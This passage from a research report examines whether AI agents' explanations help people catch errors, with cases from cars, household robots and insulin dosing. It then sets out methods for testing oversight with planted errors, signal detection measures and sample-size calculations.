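- It can keep a model of what the user understands and speak up when its behaviour departs from that. This is less disruptive but also less reliable.
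- It can listen for spoken questions, which also reveal what the person is missing.

Waiting for users to ask for explanations doesn't work very well. Stange and Kopp built a robot that explained itself on request, but people hesitated to ask even when the experimenters had told them to. When they did ask, they also wanted to know about earlier behaviour, but the robot could explain only what it was doing at that moment. The researchers later gave it a searchable memory of its past actions and failures.

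An online study tested which robot behaviours benefit from an explanation. In it, 97 people watched videos of a robot doing six surprising things and then heard its reasons. The explanations made every behaviour easier to understand except the one that was clearest to begin with. They also made three of the four unwanted behaviours seem more desirable, but did not significantly change how people rated the behaviour they already liked.

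Stange and Kopp take this as a reason to explain surprising and unwanted behaviour first. That makes sense if the robot had a good reason for what it did, but if it made a mistake, an explanation that makes the behaviour seem more acceptable could lead the owner to drop a justified complaint. A robot could avoid some of this risk by ending its explanation with a choice. "I came over because I thought you called me. Should I go back?" gives the reason and makes it easy for the owner to correct the robot.

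### Faces, voices and personality

Many robots have faces, names or human voices, and some designers hope these will make explanations easier to follow. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, using an in-car robot in a driving simulator. In three tasks, the robot greeted thirty drivers, announced a phone call and told a joke. The researchers varied how much it said and whether its face showed expressions. They report benefits and limitations for both, and conclude that designers should add such features carefully.

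None of these tasks required a driver to catch an error, and each version had only 10 or 15 users. Two earlier findings that Wang and colleagues cite are more relevant to oversight. In one, people rated a self-driving car as more intelligent when it had a name, a gender and a voice, although it drove the same way. In the other, passengers liked a human-like assistant better than a touch screen or voice commands and felt more in control, but said they couldn't predict its intentions well enough.

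A friendly face could make people expect abilities that a household robot doesn't have. Human-like features are easier to justify when they give people accurate information. For example, a robot could turn its head towards the cup it is about to pick up, so that someone has time to correct it if it has chosen the wrong one. A smile after a failed task would not help the owner work out what to fix.

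### Diabetes: checking advice about a dose

Some agents used in diabetes care give advice, and others act on their own. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. Too little insulin does harm over hours or days, while too much can make them lose consciousness. An app may suggest a dose before a meal, leaving the person perhaps a minute to decide. An automated insulin delivery system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts a pump every few minutes, so its user steps in only when something seems wrong.

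A common way to calculate a mealtime dose is

dose = C / R + (G − T) / S − B,

where C is the carbohydrate in the meal and R is how much carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers. G is the current glucose level, T is the target, S is how far one unit lowers the level, and B is the insulin still active from earlier doses.

Take a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. With invented settings of R = 10, T = 6 and S = 2, a glucose level of 10 and one unit still active, the app would suggest 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. If the meal contains only 45 grams, the right answer is 5.5 units. The extra 1.5 units would lower the person's glucose by a further 3, taking it to 3 instead of 6, which is dangerously low. (These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not a guide to dosing.)

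The carbohydrate count plays the same role as the youth price in the aquarium example. If the app shows "7 units, for a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate" instead of just "Take 7 units", the person can compare the count with what is on the plate. The app could add "Are you planning to exercise?", since exercise can also lower glucose and the formula doesn't include it.

Explaining a system's advice may do harm. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of explanation for advice on managing diabetes. A rule-based explanation gives the condition behind the advice, such as planned exercise as the reason to take less insulin. An example-based explanation describes a similar situation in which the same advice applied. Rule-based explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both kinds seemed to persuade people to follow the advice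 even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than giving no explanation.

The researchers suggest that both explanations covered only a single decision and left out the underlying reasons someone would need to judge whether the advice made sense. The experiment with loan applicants had a similar outcome. It is easy to find an example for almost any advice, so an example can make a wrong dose look as well supported as a right one.

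### Automated insulin delivery

A pump that acts by itself makes checking harder, because its records can be accurate and still give the wrong picture.

| What the device has on record | What may have happened | How the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Very low glucose during the night | The person is lying on the sensor, which can lower its reading | A finger-prick test |
| Two units delivered | The tube is bent or has come loose, so the insulin didn't reach the body | Looking at the tube, and testing whether glucose falls |
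| No meal | The person ate and forgot to enter it | Their own memory |

In the second case, "I gave you extra insulin because your glucose was high" would faithfully explain the pump's decision, but it might reassure the user when they should be looking for a leak. A more useful alert would be "Your glucose is still rising after two extra doses. Check the tube and do a finger-prick test." From this, the user learns that the doses haven't worked as predicted and how to find out why.

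An alert that wakes someone at 3 a.m. should be even shorter and start with the action. The device can give a fuller explanation in the morning, when the person may want to know why it paused their insulin and whether to change a setting. False alarms are a particular problem at night, because a user who has got up for several may silence the next one.

Most commercial systems adjust insulin in the background but still depend on users to enter their meals. They typically show the glucose level, which way it is moving and how much insulin the pump has given, so users can see what is happening but often have to work out why. People who live with diabetes may become very good at this because they can learn from thousands of readings, but someone who started using a pump last week or a babysitter who hears the alarm doesn't have that experience.

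### What carries over from one domain to another

The most consistent result is that people do better when an explanation gives a specific circumstance than when it names an action. "Obstacle ahead" worked better than "Car is braking" in at least some respects, and "hidden from view" worked better than "could not find the object". Users of Wang, Calandra and Klös's kitchen robot also preferred explanations that gave specific circumstances. People can also check these explanations if they can see the road, the shelf or the plate.

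The right amount of detail and the best time to give it vary with the situation. A robot's owner benefited from hearing about the last completed step, but a driver in an emergency has no time for it. A car can wait 20 seconds to tell a passenger about a late arrival, but a request for the driver to take over would be useless after that delay.

It is equally hard to set a standard for when agents should stay silent. A passenger watching the road may welcome silence, and someone asleep with an insulin pump depends on it. But if a household robot stops in the kitchen and gives no explanation, its owner can't tell why. Designers can allow more silence when users can tell in another way that the agent is working properly, such as from a status light that goes out if the software fails.

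Users' ability to act on an explanation varies too. A robot's owner can move the cereal box, and a person with diabetes can test their blood. A passenger in a driverless taxi may fully understand that the car has misjudged a junction but have no way to help except to ask it to stop, and a better explanation would not give them more control.

The biggest uncertainty is whether any of these explanations would help people reject an agent's mistakes. The cars in the experiments braked for real obstacles, and the robots had already stopped. Only the diabetes study gave people wrong advice, and its explanations made them more likely to follow it. The results for loans and remote vehicles were similar, so designers of explanations for cars or homes should assume theirs could have the same effect until a test with deliberate errors shows otherwise.

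## Testing whether the support improves oversight

A test with deliberate errors needs a definition of success. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly defines effective oversight by its positive effect on outcomes. By either definition, a parent who fully understands the aquarium agent but still buys the wrong passes has not overseen it effectively.

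Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A designer should choose the goal before testing. Support for handover may be enough for a robot that stops when it gets stuck, but the user of a shopping agent that carries on after a mistake needs to be able to detect errors.

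### A procedure with planted errors

Researchers can plant, or "seed", errors in an agent's work so that they know which actions are wrong. A practical procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect mistakes that the agent has really made, from its logs, users' complaints and trial runs. Include different kinds, such as a wrong fact, an unstated assumption, a missing item and a false report that an action succeeded.
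2. Check that each error matters, and that a careful user could catch it using what they know, what the screen shows or what they can look up.
3. Prepare a correct and a wrong version of each task, and let the product's own software explain both. Researchers who write the explanations by hand may give the error away, or make the explanation clearer than the product would.
4. Decide what share of the tasks will contain an error, and place the errors at random. Give each participant only one version of each task.
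5. Assign participants at random to use the agent with the new support, use it without explanations, or do the tasks themselves.
6. Let participants check, question, correct or ignore the agent as they would at home, and record what they do.
7. Prevent the planted errors from causing real harm, and tell participants about them afterwards.

The test needs at least four measures, because a design can do well on any one of them and still be useless.

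| Measure | What to count | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Planted errors for which the user identifies the actual problem | A lucky rejection counts as a success |
| False alarms | Correct actions that the user rejects or changes | A user who rejects everything gets a perfect detection score |
| Time | Minutes until the final result, including checks and repairs | The support may take longer than doing the task by hand |
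| Correction success | Planted errors that the user turns into a correct result | Users may notice errors that they can't fix |

The correction rate should be calculated as a share of all the planted errors. If users notice 15 out of 25 errors and fix 12, they have corrected 48%. Dividing 12 by 15 gives 80%, but leaves out the ten errors that nobody noticed.

### Comparing with the user alone and the agent alone

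Researchers can measure what the support adds by comparing users who receive it with the group without explanations. Comparing them with the group working alone shows whether delegating the task and checking the result is better than not using the agent. Researchers should also score the agent's work before anyone reviews it, which takes no extra participants and shows whether the user's involvement improves the result.

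These baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against people working alone, and against whichever did better alone in the same experiment, the person or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger analysis published in October 2026, covers only generative AI. This table gives the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

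| Analysis | Combination compared with people alone | Combination compared with the better of person or AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| 2026 | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

A negative figure means that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, not necessarily worse than both. In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 73%. When the same researchers tested bird pictures, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the combination 90%.

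Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Across the 2024 experiments, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). A test of an agent should therefore include people who know as little about the task as the agent's real users. For example, a professional travel agent might catch errors in an itinerary that most travellers would miss.

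Neither explanations nor confidence information made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but the 2026 analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This is weak evidence that explanations improve oversight, because the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways, and people could make these gains just by accepting good advice more often.

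The analyses are also limited as a guide to consumer agents. About 85% of the 2024 results came from tasks where people chose from fixed options, so they provide little evidence about supervising a long series of actions. The 2026 analysis is much larger, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 results allowed the comparison with the better of the two. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

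The negative averages don't justify removing the user from tasks that depend on the user's wishes or circumstances, such as where the family lives. Dividing the work may be a better answer, for example by asking the parent about residency and leaving the arithmetic to the agent. In the 2024 analysis, when people and AI handled different parts of the task, the combination did better on average than the better of the two alone, but this result came from only three experiments and was not statistically significant. The 2026 analysis found that combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, but this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the difference.

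### Why satisfaction, trust and reported understanding are not enough

Ratings are much easier to collect than detection rates, but the worse design can receive higher ratings. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias.

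The clearest example in their review is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Some participants had to make an initial decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Others saw the suggestion with a simple explanation or a statement of uncertainty. When the AI was wrong, the first group relied on it less. But participants preferred and trusted the simpler versions, and their ratings correlated negatively with their performance. A company that chose the version with the highest satisfaction score would have chosen one that led users to accept more of the AI's errors.

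People's behavior can also differ from what they say about trust. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. The review also covers a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Asking the radiologists whether they felt able to judge mammograms would not have revealed how much wrong suggestions affected them.

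Researchers can test understanding more directly by asking people to predict what the AI will do. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested 20 students this way, having them think aloud as they predicted an AI's classifications of wine and other things. The explanations showed how important each property was. Some students learned to predict from the importance scores alone and ignored the properties' values, although a property's importance depends partly on its value. A student using this flawed rule could still sincerely report understanding the explanation.

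A user who accurately predicts what an agent will do may still be unable to catch its errors. For example, a parent might correctly predict that the agent will use $20 as the youth price without knowing that the aquarium charges $18. Prediction tests can help designers find out why an explanation fails, but designers still need to measure the detection rate.

Studies of automation bias disagree. Romeo and Conti describe some that found no general tendency to follow the AI, but found that people accepted advice that matched their existing beliefs. Their review also focused on professionals, and some of its studies came from reference lists and the reviewers' own files, so it can't show how common automation bias is at home. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people may switch off a safeguard that annoys them, but it should be reported separately and not be allowed to make up for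 a low detection rate.

### When accuracy rises but users catch no more errors

Suppose people judge 100 of an agent's actions, 75 correct and 25 wrong. A new explanation raises their hit rate from 90% to 95% but leaves their correct-rejection rate at 60%. These numbers are invented, but the western Australian vehicle experiments produced a similar pattern.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
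|---|---|---|
| Correct actions accepted, on average | 67.5 of 75 | 71.25 of 75 |
| Wrong actions rejected, on average | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 86.25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.90 |
| Bias (c) | −0.51 | −0.70 |

Accuracy rises by nearly four percentage points, but users still accept ten wrong actions. If each wrong acceptance costs $50 and each needless rejection costs $2, the total loss falls by about 1.5%, from $515 to $507.50.

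The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give a particular answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses it in two online experiments on checking information that an AI has extracted.

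The theory assumes that each action gives the user some impression of how correct it is, and that the user accepts the action if this impression is strong enough. Let H be the hit rate and R the correct-rejection rate, so that 1 − R is the share of wrong actions that the user accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(1 − R)

c = −[z(H) + z(1 − R)] / 2.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below 0, so z(0.5) = 0. Similarly, z(0.90) = 1.2816, z(0.95) = 1.6449 and z(0.40) = −0.2533. In the example:

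- Without the explanation, d′ = 1.2816 + 0.2533 = 1.53, and c = −(1.2816 − 0.2533) / 2 = −0.51.
- With the explanation, d′ = 1.6449 + 0.2533 = 1.90, and c = −(1.6449 − 0.2533) / 2 = −0.70.

A higher d′ means users are better at telling correct actions from wrong ones. A negative c means they lean towards accepting, and c has become more negative. If the explanation had improved sensitivity without changing the bias, users would have accepted about 93% of the correct actions and rejected about 67% of the wrong ones, catching about 17 errors instead of 15.

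Reporting only d′ would also make this explanation look like a success, so researchers should report the two rates as well. They also need to be careful when calculating d′ for one person from a handful of errors, because z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count in each of the four cells in the table of accepted and rejected actions.

### When errors are rare

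A quarter of the actions in this example are wrong, but few people would keep using an agent that failed so often. At an error rate of 2%, a participant given 50 tasks would see one error on average, and about 36% of participants (0.98⁵⁰) would have no error to catch.

Planting more errors gives researchers more data but may change how people behave. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational to pay less attention to a system that works reliably, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness". Participants who have just caught three errors will probably look for a fourth. A test with many errors therefore probably overestimates how many errors people would catch at home.

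Designers can deal with this by running two tests. They can first compare several designs with a modest number of people, in a test where 25% of actions are wrong. The best design then goes into a larger test, where each person sees one planted error after a long run of correct work. Anthropic tested permission prompts this way, with a single dangerous command per person.

### How many participants a test needs

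The number of participants depends on how many errors they judge and how large an improvement the researchers want to detect. If each person judges one error, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates without and with the support. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% takes about 150 people per group, and a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350. If the researchers waited for natural errors at a rate of 2%, collecting 150 of them would take about 7,500 tasks per group.

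Having each person judge several errors reduces the number of people but doesn't give as much information as the same number of errors judged by different people. A careful person tends to catch many errors and a careless one few. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of judgements by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of errors per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. With ten errors per person and ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The 150 judgements become 420, which would take 42 people per group instead of 15.

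Small studies can still reveal confusing wording or a button that nobody finds, but they can't show that two designs help users catch errors equally well. The last Magentic-UI comparison, for example, had only 24 judgements of wrong answers per design, so it could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement.

### Making the test resemble real use

If researchers tell participants to look for mistakes, they may check more carefully than they would at home. In a 2023 hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti summarise, people put more effort into checking after learning that the AI might make errors. A test should give participants the same warnings the product gives its users, and no others.

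The stakes should also be realistic, for instance by letting participants keep any money they don't lose by accepting a wrong order. Researchers need to measure the effect of these stakes, because higher stakes may not make people more careful. Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing people's responsibility had no significant effect on how much they checked. In a 2020 experiment by Sato and colleagues, participants in a high-risk condition trusted an imperfect warning system more, whatever its reliability.

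The order of tasks can also affect the results. Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. If only one group sees the system make an error in the first task, the resulting difference between groups could look like an effect of the explanation. When the same people try two designs, half should start with each. Researchers should also report early and late results separately, since people may need practice to read a detailed display, or may stop reading it once it becomes familiar.

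An hour-long laboratory study can't show how people use an assistant after a month. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. A field study could follow 200 people who each give an office assistant 25 tasks a week. If researchers planted one error per person every fortnight, or one in 50 tasks, there would be 200 errors to catch each fortnight. If users caught 120 of them in the first fortnight and 90 in the fourth, the drop from 60% to 45% would be too large to attribute to chance.

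Such a study needs a comparison group that receives no explanations at any point, because error detection might decline just as much in that group. Participants should agree in advance to occasional planted errors, and the software should intercept any wrong payment, message or deletion before it takes effect. At the end, participants could do a few tasks without the agent to show whether they have lost any skill.

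### Finding out why users missed an error

Designers can tell from a low detection rate that the support failed, but not what to change. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person must meet four conditions to oversee a system effectively. The aquarium examples are invented.

| Condition | What it means | How a parent might fall short | What to examine in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | The parent enters the resident price, but the agent ignores it | Whether each control has the promised effect |
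| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The screen never mentions non-resident prices | Whether the relevant fact appeared, and whether the user noticed and understood it |
| Self-control | The person can pay attention and carry out a decision | The parent is exhausted | Detection late in a session, or alongside another task |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | The parent notices a doubtful price but just wants to finish | Whether users saw the problem and let it pass |

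Explanations mainly help with epistemic access. A clearer explanation won't help a parent whose correction has no effect, and may do little for one who is too tired to read it. Epistemic access can also fail at different points, and Gaube and colleagues separate whether information is available, whether the person detects it and whether they interpret it correctly. If the residency assumption never appeared, the designer has to add it. If users missed it below a long list of steps, the designer should move it. If they saw it but thought "non-resident" meant "non-member", the designer should change the wording.

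Sterz and colleagues also warn of role conflicts when people oversee a system they are using for their own decisions, as almost every user of a consumer agent does. For example, a parent booking a family outing wants to finish the booking, and no explanation removes that wish.

The four conditions are based on argument, not experiment, and by design they don't specify how much knowledge or control is enough. They are more useful for diagnosing a poor test result than for predicting a good one.

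### An acceptance checklist

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss a similar problem with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor can quickly confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseer has received training, but neither shows that the overseer will catch an error. Experiments provide better evidence, but they are expensive and their results may not apply elsewhere. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches. For a consumer agent, a company could do so with a checklist based on test results:

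- The planted errors reflect the agent's real mistakes, and the product's own software explained them.
- The participants know about as much about the task and the agent as the intended users.
- People with the support caught more errors than people without explanations, by a margin that the company set before the test.
- They did not reject or spoil so many more correct actions that the benefit disappeared.
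- They turned enough of the planted errors into correct results, counting the errors that nobody noticed.
- Using the agent, including checks and repairs, saved enough time or improved the result enough to justify not doing the task by hand.
- The user's involvement reduced harm compared with leaving the agent's work unreviewed.
- The improvement held up when errors were rare and after several weeks of use.
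- The company will repeat the test when it makes a major change to the agent, its explanations or its intended users.
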